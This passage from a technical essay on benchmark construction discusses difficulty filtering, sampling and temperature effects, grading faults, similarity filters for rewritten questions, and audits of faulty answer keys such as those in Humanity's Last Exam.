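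The rules that keep only problems of middling difficulty come mostly from training too. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. If all the answers are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so developers drop problems that are too hard as well as those that are too easy. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes sampling 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and removing the problems that the model never solved or solved too often. Mistral first filtered the collection with an older model, trained a better one on the remaining problems, and then filtered the whole collection again with the better model. Filtering with the older model alone would have removed many good problems as unsolvable. Difficulty filtering cut the collection from 501,000 problems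 to 38,000.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran a weak model and a strong one 16 times each on every training problem. They dropped a problem if any of these held:

- The weak model solved it at least 15 times.
- The strong model never solved it.
- The weak model solved it more often than the strong one.

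They added stricter rules for two subjects. In mathematics, they also dropped a problem if the strong model solved it at least 75% of the time and led the weak one by no more than six solutions out of 16. In science, they kept a problem only if the strong model led by at least eight. Across all subjects, difficulty filtering cut the set from about 210,000 problems to 92,000.

These filters are good examples of repeated sampling, but their thresholds are unsuitable for building a misleading test because they discard the problems that a model never solves, which an all-wrong rule keeps. Cheng and colleagues suspect that many of these problems are ambiguous or have wrong answers recorded, so a test built with an all-wrong rule may include many flawed questions.

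Even with 16 samples, a weak model can outscore a strong one by chance. If each has a 50% chance of solving a problem, they will tie about 14% of the time, and the weak model will come out ahead about 43% of the time, causing the rule to drop the problem. Cheng and colleagues treat such a result as a likely sign of a wrong label, but for problems of medium difficulty it could easily be luck. Requiring the weak model to lead by several correct solutions would make the rule more reliable.

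### Stopping at the first correct answer

Under an all-wrong rule, a single correct answer settles the matter and the remaining samples are unnecessary. With a limit of five, the average number of samples per question is

$$1 + e + e^2 + e^3 + e^4 = \frac{1 - e^5}{1 - e}$$

With early stopping, a question takes an average of 1.25 samples at an error rate of 0.2, 1.94 at 0.5 and 4.10 at 0.9. In the example pool of 10,000 questions, stopping early selects the same questions with about 13,400 samples instead of 50,000, or 73% fewer.

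Stopping early saves less under looser rules. If a question needs at least four wrong answers out of five, the developer can stop after the second correct answer or the fourth wrong one, which takes about 2.5 samples on average at an error rate of 0.2. With the rule of 16 out of 20, the developer can stop after the fifth correct answer, about six samples into an easy question, so this more accurate rule takes far fewer samples than it first appears to.

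Early stopping makes the observed share of wrong answers too low. At a true error rate of 0.5, the average share is only 31%, because every sequence that stops early ends with a correct answer. A developer who uses these shares to report the difficulty of the whole pool will make it look easier than it is. The beta fit in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* avoids this problem because it allows a different number of samples for each question, and stopping early doesn't affect the fit as long as the decision to stop depends only on the answers so far. The developer can also draw all the samples for a few hundred randomly chosen questions and describe the pool from those.

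### When five samples are really one

All these calculations assume five separate draws. But near a temperature of zero, five answers give little more information than one, and the error rate itself changes. In the earlier two-token example, a wrong answer with a 60% probability at a temperature of 1 would have a 98% probability at 0.1.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how much temperature matters by asking models each question ten times at three temperatures. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a four-option test of general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of all questions on which a model chose the same wrong option at least nine times.

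| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 22% | 12% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 17% | 16% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-instruct | 29% | 29% | 29% |

For the small Llama model, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 would remove about two thirds of the selected questions, although its overall accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. Temperature made less difference for the larger models. Even at a temperature of 1.0, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 94% of questions. Repeating a question adds little information for such a model, because if one answer is wrong, all ten usually are.

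But this may not hold for models that reason at length. In most of these tests, Pinhanez and colleagues limited each answer to three tokens, just enough for a letter. When a model writes out its reasoning, repeated samples can diverge at many more points.

A low temperature can also distort scores. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, relays a warning from Miller, who gives a true/false example in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. The score rises because the model now always gets right the questions it usually got right before, not because it has improved.

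A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

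Responses vary at temperature zero because of rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order depends on how many requests the server is processing at once. When software fixed the order, all 1,000 responses were the same. This variation mostly affects answers where two tokens are nearly tied, so it is no substitute for sampling at the temperature people will use. Some reasoning models can't be run at temperature zero anyway, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark.

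It is not clear whether Huang and colleagues drew the five answers in their search at their generation setting of 0.7 or their evaluation setting of 0.001. The search is part of generation, which suggests 0.7. But they say they chose 0.7 to get more creative responses, and that reason only makes sense for the model writing the distractions.

GPT-4o-mini scored 18.5% on questions that it had failed five times out of five. If the search had also used a temperature of 0.001, the model should have repeated its wrong answers and scored close to zero. At 0.7, some questions could have been selected by luck, especially as the search tries many rewrites of each original. If the model has an error rate of 0.5 on each of 20 rewrites, it has a 47% chance of failing at least one of them all five times. So 0.7 seems more likely, but rounding differences and grading errors could also explain some of the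 18.5%.

Samples also lose their independence if a service caches its first answer and returns it for every identical request. Five wrong answers may then be copies of a single sample. Pinhanez and colleagues used only open-weight models, partly because commercial services may cache answers without disclosing it. Identical long answers at a temperature of 1 suggest caching.

Even independent samples measure the error rate for only one version of the prompt. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 questions in 26 set-ups, which differed in the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. Gemma4-31B scored anywhere from 31% to 89% depending on the set-up, although the temperature was always zero.

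Much of that range comes from the scoring method. Most of the set-ups took the answer from the model's text, while two took the option the model rated most probable. A developer who always reads the text can ignore that part of the range, but the order of the options still matters. With everything else fixed, the models averaged about 75% in the standard order. The average fell to 60% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all six orders that Parupudi tried, so about a fifth of the correct answers depended on the order.

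Many wrong answers presumably depend on the order of the options or the wording of the instructions. If all five selection samples use the same order, a question that is hard only in that order looks the same as one that is always hard. Shuffling the options and varying the wording for each sample requires no extra samples and gives an average error rate over the different versions.

### Being misled and guessing

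A model that guesses at random can also be wrong five times out of five. This happens 24% of the time on a four-option question, where each guess has a 3/4 probability of being wrong, and 59% of the time with ten options, as in MMLU-Pro. A pool of very obscure questions would therefore produce many that pass the rule without being misleading.

The wrong answers themselves separate the two cases fairly well. A misled model keeps choosing the same wrong option, whereas a guesser spreads its choices around. If a guesser gets a four-option question wrong five times, the probability that all five wrong answers are the same is

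$$3 \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{81}$$

Of 1,000 questions on which the model guesses, about 237 pass the all-wrong rule, but the model gives the same wrong answer every time on only about three of them.

Developers should therefore record how concentrated the wrong answers are, for example by the share that went to the most common wrong option. With so few samples, a high share can arise by chance. Among guessers who are wrong five times, at least four of the answers agree 14% of the time and at least three agree 63% of the time, so three out of five is no evidence that a question is misleading. In the earlier coffee example, three of the four wrong answers were "stunts growth", but there were only two wrong options, so a guesser's wrong answers would be at least that concentrated more than half the time.

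Wrong answers can also concentrate on one option for reasons unrelated to the question. A model that picks the first option whenever it is unsure will give the same wrong answer five times if the options stay in the same order. Shuffling the options between samples fixes this, provided the developer records the text of the chosen option rather than its letter.

For open-ended questions, someone has to decide which answers count as the same. "Car engines" and "the engine of a car" clearly do, but longer answers can share a conclusion and differ in the details. When the samples concentrate on one answer, that shows only that the model gives it often, and the answer may be correct if the answer key is wrong.

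### Correct answers marked as wrong

Some answers recorded as wrong may be correct answers that the grading software marked wrong. Random errors of this kind are fairly harmless if the rule selects a question only when all five sampled answers are marked wrong. If the grader rejects 5% of correct answers at random, a question that the model always gets right has about one chance in three million of being selected. Accepting wrong answers does more damage under this rule. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, the rule misses about 23% of the questions that the model always gets wrong.

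The serious problem is a grading fault that happens every time. Suppose the key is "3/4", the model writes "0.75" and the software compares only the text. The model's answer is correct but would be marked wrong in all five samples, or in all 100. If 0.5% of the questions in the example pool have a fault like this, about 50 of them enter the test along with about 90 others, and more than a third of the test measures grading faults instead of the model's mistakes. Taking more samples raises the share of faulty questions, because questions selected by chance drop out and the faulty ones stay.

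Good software can handle the fraction example. Mistral's mathematics grader converts both answers to a standard form before comparing them. But Mistral's training reward gives zero to any response in the wrong format, without checking whether the answer is correct. That makes sense for teaching a model to follow a format, but on a test it would count a correct answer outside the required box as an error. The three-token limit that Pinhanez and colleagues used carries a similar risk, since a response that starts with "The answer is" would be cut off before it gives a letter.

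Models that grade free-form answers also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to grade answers to science questions, and they set stricter thresholds for those questions partly because its grades were less reliable.

Huang and colleagues used a second model even for multiple choice. The victim reasoned step by step in up to 1,024 tokens, and the second model then picked out its final answer. The instructions required one of the listed options and made no provision for a response without a final answer, so the second model had to choose one even if the victim ran out of tokens. The second model could easily misread a response that discusses a tempting wrong option at length before rejecting it, and their rewrites encourage such responses.

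SimpleQA has a separate category for questions that a model does not attempt. Similarly, refusals, empty responses, answers cut off by the length limit and answers that the software cannot read should each have their own count and stay out of the error rate. Someone should then read a few dozen of the remaining responses marked wrong before applying the threshold, because a reader will usually notice a fault that repeats every time.

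## What similarity filters catch and miss

A bad rewrite, like a grading fault, can make a correct answer count as wrong every time. Suppose a question asks for p in "24 = 2p" and the key is 12. A rewriting model changes the equation to "24 = 3p", but the developer keeps the old key. A model that correctly answers 8 will fail the question in every sample. A similarity filter is supposed to stop such rewrites, but it can miss this one because most similarity measures compare how texts look, and these two differ by only one digit.

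### Minimum and maximum similarity

Developers use similarity filters for three different jobs:

| Job | What the filter compares | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a rewrite faithful to its source | Rewrite and original | Minimum similarity |
| Drop near-copies that test nothing new | Rewrite and original | Maximum similarity |
| Drop duplicates from the finished test | Selected questions with each other | Maximum similarity |

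A filter that sets only a minimum similarity score favours near-copies, because a rewrite that changes nothing gets the highest score. A developer who wants rewrites to be both faithful and new also has to set a maximum.

### What each measure detects

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, counted in characters or words. Jaccard overlap is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in the two texts together. Cosine similarity starts from a list of word counts for each text. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the counts of word $i$ in the two texts, then

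$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Word order makes no difference.

The two equations come from *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for rewording questions until a model gets them wrong. The original question is "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", which has nine words, not counting the equals sign. The "3p" version shares eight of them, so its cosine with the original is 8/(√9 × √9), or 0.89. The paper also gives a faithful rewrite, "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" It has 12 words, counting "p" twice, and its cosine with the original is 9/(√9 × √14), or 0.80.

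| Compared with the original | Correct answer | Word edits | Jaccard overlap | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24 = 3p" version | 8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| "If doubling" version | 12 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

The version with a different answer is closer to the original than the faithful rewrite is, by every measure in the table. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any minimum similarity low enough to accept the faithful rewrite also accepts the other version.

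TF-IDF, a common refinement, gives more weight to words found in few questions, so that phrases like "what is the" don't make unrelated questions look alike. It hardly helps here. If "2p", "3p" and "doubling" each weigh three times as much as the other words, both cosines fall to 0.47. The TF-IDF tool in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, makes the problem worse by ignoring one-character words by default, so two questions that differ only in "3 days" and "5 days" get a cosine of exactly 1.

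Embedding cosine applies the same formula to embeddings, the long lists of numbers that a neural network produces from texts. Training makes the network produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings, so a filter can match "corn" with "maize", which it cannot do with word counts. But two questions on the same topic can have similar embeddings and different answers. Liang and colleagues use the two equations to argue that a filter should require equivalence rather than similarity.

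A simple script can catch some of these errors in arithmetic questions. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested whether models do better on the published wording of benchmark questions than on new wordings. For the mathematics questions, a script checked that each rewrite kept the same numbers and answer. Comparing the numbers would catch "24 = 3p", but it would also reject the faithful "doubling" version, which has no 2 in it, and accept "2 = 24p", which has the same numbers as the original but an answer of 1/12.

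### Asking a model whether two questions are equivalent

Liang and colleagues' search starts from multiple-choice questions that the target model answers correctly. For each question, they choose the wrong option that the model considers most likely, and then look for rewordings that make the model favour it:

1. GPT-4.1-Nano writes three rewordings of each of the three current candidates, which at the start are all copies of the original. Its instructions vary at random to encourage different wordings.
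2. The search computes the probability that the target model picks the chosen wrong option for each rewording. Only rewordings that beat the best one so far go further.
3. GPT-4.1-Mini compares each of these with the original and rejects any that are not equivalent.
4. The three candidates with the highest probability go back to step 1, for up to 30 rounds.

The search can try up to 270 rewordings of each question. It reads the probability of the wrong option directly, so it does not have to estimate that probability from repeated answers.

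In step 3, the checker accepts a rewording only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- The two questions imply each other.
- The rewording adds no information beyond the original and the answer options.
- It leaves out nothing essential.
- It preserves the meaning.
- It has the same correct answer.

The criteria overlap a lot, but the last one matters most for a test, and it rules out "24 = 3p". Comparing every rewording with the original, rather than with the version it came from, also prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed.

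Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least one of 30 answers picks a wrong option and supports it with a false explanation. Rewording the questions raised the success rate from 64% to 81% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10% to 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. But success is much easier with 30 attempts than with one. With a single attempt, the success rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from almost zero to about 18%, averaged over 16 subjects. A question with an error rate near 18% would almost never pass a rule that requires four or five wrong answers out of five. So faithful rewording seems to make the answers of a model like GPT-4o-mini less reliable without usually making the question misleading.

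The reported equivalence error was 0.00 for all three models in the main comparison, but this was almost guaranteed because the model that measured the error had already removed everything it classified as a failure. For an older attack that inserts nonsense characters, the error was between 0.96 and 0.98.

A comparison with two human raters is more informative. The checker agreed with the first rater on 86.5% of question pairs and with the second on 80.8%. It accepted every pair that either rater accepted, but its precision was only 77.4% against the first and 67.7% against the second. If "positive" means "equivalent", as seems likely, the raters rejected 23% and 32% of the rewordings that the checker passed. The published figures fit a sample of 52 pairs, in which the checker passed 31 and the raters rejected seven and ten of those 31. With so few pairs, each rejection rate has a margin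 of error of about 15 percentage points.

Liang and colleagues describe this as reasonably strong agreement, but a filter that passes one bad rewording for every two or three good ones is too weak to use on its own. Some of the rejected rewordings may still have the same answer, since a rewording can fail on any of the criteria. One of their published examples starts with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" Over several rounds, the "wild progenitor" becomes an "ancient plant" and then a "historical plant". The answer is probably still the same, but the detail that the plant is wild has been lost.

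Running a model as judge on every candidate takes a lot of compute. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, studied models that answer questions from supplied documents. For search methods that generate thousands of candidates, they set a minimum embedding cosine during the search, then used a language model at the end to check whether the original question and its rewrite implied each other. This is a sensible compromise, although the cosine filter may discard good rewrites that the judge would have accepted.

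Another of their methods prompts a model to try ambiguity and subtle hints when rewriting questions, while a separate judge penalises any rewrite that isn't equivalent to the original. These aims conflict, because an ambiguous rewrite of a clear question isn't really equivalent to it. A search like this will tend to find rewrites that the judge wrongly accepts as equivalent.

### When the answer should change

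"24 = 3p" is a good candidate for an answer-changing rewrite of "24 = 2p". High text similarity is useful here because the rewrite should lead a model to give the old answer. But the developer also needs proof that the answer is different, and a judge's verdict that the questions are not equivalent doesn't provide it. For example, "36 = 3p" is a different question from "24 = 2p", but its answer is also 12, so a model that repeated the old answer would get it right.

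For arithmetic, a program can solve the new question and compare the result with the old answer key. If the question is multiple choice, the new answer must also be among the options. In Liang and colleagues' example, the options are 4, 8, 12 and 24, so "24 = 3p" is usable if the key is changed to 8, but "24 = 5p" has no correct option.

Checking a rewritten factual question requires a person or another model to answer it without seeing the original answer. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2026) used a related check on rewrites meant to preserve the answer. The rewriting model wrote its own answer to each new question, and a judge compared that answer with the original. Rewrites were discarded if the question or answer differed too much from the original. The same check would work for rewrites meant to change the answer if it required the answers to differ.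 But the rewriting model had already been given the correct answer, so the check was not independent.

Majurski and Matuszek's results also show that a rewrite can pass a similarity filter and still be much easier or harder than its original. They used background information to make questions less ambiguous, and discarded any rewrite that the judge rated as giving away more of the answer than the original did. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on part of Humanity's Last Exam still rose from 14% to 37%. One of their examples, from a different dataset, asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals. The rewrite asks which part of the electromagnetic spectrum those lasers operate in. "Solid-state lasers" would be a reasonable answer to the original but not to the rewrite. A developer who finds different error rates for an original and its rewrite may therefore be measuring a difference in clarity.

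### Added context and the human check

None of these filters suits rewrites that add distracting context. Liang and colleagues' rule against new information would reject them all, and so would a high minimum cosine. If a rewrite keeps the original question and adds only new words, with no word repeated, its cosine with the original is $1/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the rewrite's length divided by the original's. A rewrite five times as long scores 0.45, and one ten times as long scores 0.32. A minimum of 0.8 would limit rewrites to about 1.6 times the original length.

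Huang and colleagues limited the rewritten text to ten times the original length, which did little to keep the two texts alike. They set the limit because models do worse on long inputs, but it was too loose to rule out that effect, since longer wording alone lowered accuracy in their comparison of rewriting methods.

For their other filter, they asked a language model whether the added text would change the answer. That is the right question for this kind of rewrite, but they described the added text in the prompt as "irrelevant distractions", which assumes part of what the model was supposed to check. A neutral prompt would give the model the whole rewritten question to answer.

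Huang and colleagues also had people check 800 of the rewritten questions, 200 from each dataset. Five computer science undergraduates, in two groups, judged whether each rewrite was equivalent to its original and whether the answer had stayed the same. Depending on the dataset, they considered 87% to 94% of the rewrites equivalent and thought the answer was unchanged in 91% to 99%. The table gives the number of rewrites, out of 200 per dataset, that failed each check.

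| Dataset | Not equivalent | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 26 | 18 |
| OpenbookQA | 19 | 12 |
| MMLU | 13 | 3 |
| TruthfulQA | 12 | 2 |

In total, the raters found 70 rewrites that were not equivalent and 35 with a changed answer. They must have used a looser idea of equivalence than Liang and colleagues, because every rewrite contains added information. The answer column is therefore more useful. Its count may still be too low, since a person who has just read the original knows which parts of the rewrite to ignore.

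A question about James shows how added text can change the answer. James has decided to compete, and the question asks what could happen if he does. The options are "winners and losers", "might win", "perform better", "lose" and "enemies", and the answer marked correct is "might win". The rewrite adds two sentences. The one before the question is about competition creating conflict between people who used to work together, and the one after it is about rivalries that turn acquaintances into adversaries. GPT-4o-mini answered the original correctly but chose "enemies" for the rewrite, explaining that the text pointed to rivalry.

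"Enemies" is a defensible answer to the rewritten question. The question asks what could happen to James if he competes, and the added sentences describe one such outcome. The original was already weak, since "lose" is also a possible outcome, and the new text gives the reader a reason to prefer one of the other options. The coffee question has a milder version of the same problem.

### Why selection favours the filter's mistakes

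If a rewrite changes the correct answer but keeps the old key, a model that answers correctly every time is marked wrong every time, so the question passes an all-wrong rule. A sound rewrite passes only if the model keeps making mistakes. Even if few faulty rewrites get through the similarity filter, they can therefore make up a much larger share of the selected questions. The problem grows as models improve, because a better model makes fewer real mistakes but is still marked wrong on just as many questions with wrong keys.

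A search for high error rates also selects, in effect, for faults that the filter misses. In Liang and colleagues' example, the target wrong option is 8. If a rewording changed "2p" to "3p", the probability of that option would rise sharply, because 8 would now be correct. The search would rank this rewording at the top, and only the checker could reject it. The checker therefore receives a higher proportion of faulty rewordings than a typical sample contains, and its accuracy on typical pairs is a poor guide to how many faults remain at the end.

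It is better to measure the fault rate on the questions that remain after selection, as Huang and colleagues did. Their raters found a changed answer in 35 of 800 rewrites (4.4%), but the rate for CommonsenseQA was 9%. In their larger experiment, GPT-4o-mini got 78% of the rewritten CommonsenseQA questions wrong. If it failed every question with a changed answer, those questions would account for about one in nine of its errors.

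### Near-copies and duplicates

For their audit, Opoku and Banahene wrote two new versions of each of 200 questions from ARC, a science test, and 200 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For ARC, they required a Jaccard overlap below 0.80 with the original and rewrote 12 versions that failed. They forgot to apply this rule to GSM8K, where the script rejected only exact copies, and later found that 21 of the 200 GSM8K questions had a version at or above the limit. In the most extreme case, one word in 19 had changed, turning a discounted bag into a discounted jacket.

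A model will usually answer a near-copy the same way as the original, so near-copies should make the difference between old and new wordings look smaller than it is. The effect was small in this case, since leaving out the 21 questions changed the estimated difference for each model by at most 1.3 percentage points, well within the margins of error of 3.5 to 5.8 points. But near-copies affected only about a tenth of the questions, and Opoku and Banahene had not selected any of them for model errors.

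If a test keeps only the questions a model gets wrong, most near-copies of easy questions would drop out. The remaining near-copies would mostly come from originals that the model already got wrong, and the developer might mistakenly credit the rewriting for their difficulty. Testing the model on the originals too would reveal this.

A limit on word overlap removes close rewrites of existing questions, but a model that has learned the original question may still answer a looser rewrite correctly. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 of the GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the wording used in training and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, both compared with questions left out of the training. By this estimate, about three quarters of the benefit carried over to the rewordings, although the interval runs from 50% to 113%.

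Duplicates among the selected questions make a test look larger than it is. Huang and colleagues kept at most three successful rewrites from each branch of the search, but they did not check how similar those rewrites were, and all of them contain the same original question. If a test has three rewrites of each of 100 original questions, and results on rewrites of the same original have a correlation of 0.6, its 300 questions are about as informative as 136 independent ones.

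Text similarity is a poor guide to duplicates for the same reason it is a poor guide to faithfulness. It would flag "24 = 2p" and "24 = 3p" as duplicates, although they have different answers, and it could miss two rewordings of one question that share few words. Recording which original each rewrite came from is simpler and more reliable. The developer can then keep one rewrite per original, or keep them all and treat all rewrites of the same original as a single unit when calculating margins of error. A similarity search is still useful for finding duplicates among the originals.

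## Telling misleading questions from broken ones

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate questions, of which 20 have wrong answer keys, 49 are misleading and 931 are ordinary, and keeps those that a model gets wrong in all five attempts.

| Kind of question | In the pool | Error rate | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 20 | 0.95 | 15 |
| Misleading | 49 | 0.9 | 29 |
| Ordinary | 931 | 0.1 | under 0.01 |

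Questions with wrong keys make up 2% of the pool but about 35% of the questions that pass. They pass only slightly more often than misleading questions do, with 0.41 wrong keys per misleading question before selection and 0.53 after. Their share rises so much because the rule removes the 931 ordinary questions. Finding that only 2% of the pool's keys are wrong therefore tells a developer little about the finished test. The share of wrong keys in the test depends on how common they are relative to misleading questions, which are rare. If the pool had half as many misleading questions, wrong keys would make up 52% of the test.

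A stricter rule that requires 20 wrong answers out of 20 raises the share of wrong answer keys to 55%, because a misleading question is more likely than a broken one to get an occasional correct answer. Lowering the requirement to 16 wrong answers out of 20 reduces the share to 30%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented real case is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. Contributors competed for a share of $500,000, and people reviewed only the questions that several leading models had failed. Multiple-choice questions passed this filter only if the models did no better than chance. According to the benchmark's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, 13,000 of over 70,000 submissions passed.

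A question with a wrong answer key almost always passes such a filter. If 5% of the submissions had wrong keys and nearly all of those passed, they would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%. It is unknown how many submissions were faulty, but a contest for questions that models fail probably attracts more faulty questions than an ordinary exam does.

The organisers had reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields assess the questions, and a second round of review chose the final set. But according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of the question writer's explanation of the answer if that would take more than five minutes. Checking a research-level answer often takes longer, so many answer keys must have depended largely on the writer's word.

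In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. Using its own literature-search agent and independent experts, it estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the recorded answers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that roughly 50% of the answers were supported and 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depends on interpretation.

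One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of atoms of it, they expect it to be a solid, and some doubt that it counts as noble. FutureHouse also found that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answered radon, the rarest one in nature, would have been marked wrong. FutureHouse blamed "gotcha" questions like this on the incentive to write questions that models fail. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

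Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper, reporting an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, and about 18% in a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They added that the 18% would rise to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to the one FutureHouse had used. FutureHouse put the margin of error on its 29% at 3.7 percentage points, so 25% falls just outside its range. But the 25% has some uncertainty too, so the two estimates may not conflict.

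They also argued that experts disagree about as often on other difficult tests. That is a fair defence of the question writers, but it doesn't fix the scoring. If experts are split between two answers and the key lists only one, a model that gives the other is still marked wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified* (2026). Experts judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately, and several leading models made eight attempts at each question as a cross-check. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs may have concerned only the rationale, so the 1,143 repaired questions did not necessarily all have wrong answer keys.

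The change in scores is a better guide. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer key was wrong. If scores on the other questions hardly changed, about a quarter of the questions must have been faulty. Experts made the final decisions on repairs, but models proposed some of them, so the new answer keys may favour answers that models tend to give.

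On September 17, 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a copy of the benchmark that it had spent a year correcting with outside experts. Scale Labs describes it as a replacement to use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which faulty answer keys prevent further progress. If 18% of the keys were wrong, for example, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 82%.

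The new version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve, which partly offsets the corrections. When several models give the recorded answer to a question, their agreement is good evidence that the answer is correct, so the easy questions were probably among the least likely to be broken. Scale Labs gives no error rate for the new version, so it is hard to know whether the corrections or the replacements had the larger effect.

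### Finding faults in the models' answers

Because experts are expensive, developers have looked for signs of a faulty question that they can compute from the models' answers. The simplest sign is that the samples agree with each other but not with the answer key. When Mistral filtered mathematics problems for *Magistral*, it removed those where most solutions reached the same answer but that answer differed from the recorded one.

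Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about an open-weight model, describes a more detailed version for science questions taken from online forums. A model attempts each question several times. A diagnosis step then looks at the question, the key and the graded attempts together, and sorts the failures:

- If several attempts agree against the key, the key is probably wrong.
- If a rejected attempt is defensible under another reading, the question is ambiguous.
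- If equivalent answers received different grades, the fault lies with the grader.
- Anything else counts as real difficulty.

Reflection AI also adopted Cheng and colleagues' rule of dropping questions on which a weak model beats a strong one. The reasoning is that a stronger model should do better on sound questions, but when the answer key is wrong, it loses the mark for giving the true answer. The report doesn't give the precision of either check (the share of flagged questions that are faulty).

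When a developer has results from many models instead of two, they can also check how each question correlates with the others. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, starting from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If one number captures a model's ability, models that get one question right should also tend to get any other question right, so the correlation between two questions should not be negative. They averaged each question's correlations with all the others and flagged the questions with the lowest averages.

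Truong and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. People with relevant knowledge then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions per benchmark. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. For comparison, earlier reviewers had found faults in 88 of 997 questions from GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, so 50 of those questions chosen at random would have included about four faulty ones.

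Some of the faults would be hard to spot by reading the question and key alone. In one GSM8K question, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The key is correctly 7, but the grading software accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had turned the Thai numeral for seven into the similar-looking one for three, so the correct option was missing.

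Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models for this method, from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training make similar mistakes. They also tried a cheaper check, in which OpenAI's o1 read the first 100 GSM8K questions with their answer keys and some sample responses. o1's precision was 98%, but 93% of the invalid questions had grading faults like the "$7.00" one, and these are probably easier to recognise than a wrong key on an expert question.

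Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used results from 114 models on 20,986 questions. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty, along with a measure of how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. It estimates all of these together from a table of who answered which questions correctly. In their version, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ matches the key is

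$$P = c + (d - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability starts near $c$ for very weak models and approaches $d$ for very strong ones. On a sound question, $d$ should be close to 1.

Land and Bikel fitted a curve to each question twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, which makes the probability of matching the key fall as models get better. They flagged the 874 questions that this falling curve fitted better. By their labels, 81% of these had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, leaving aside those with no clear best answer, 95% had wrong keys. A simpler measure, how often the ten best models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%, so a developer could get most of the benefit without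 fitting curves.

| Sign of a fault | Measured precision | Who judged the flagged questions |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree on an answer other than the key | Not reported | |
| A weak model beats a strong one | Not reported | |
| Low correlation with other questions (Truong and colleagues) | Up to 84% of the top 50 | Human reviewers |
| Success falls as ability rises (Land and Bikel) | 95% of the top 200 | GPT-5.4, combining several models' judgements |
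| A model reviews the question, key and responses (Truong and colleagues) | 98% | Human reviewers |

### Why a good question looks like a broken one

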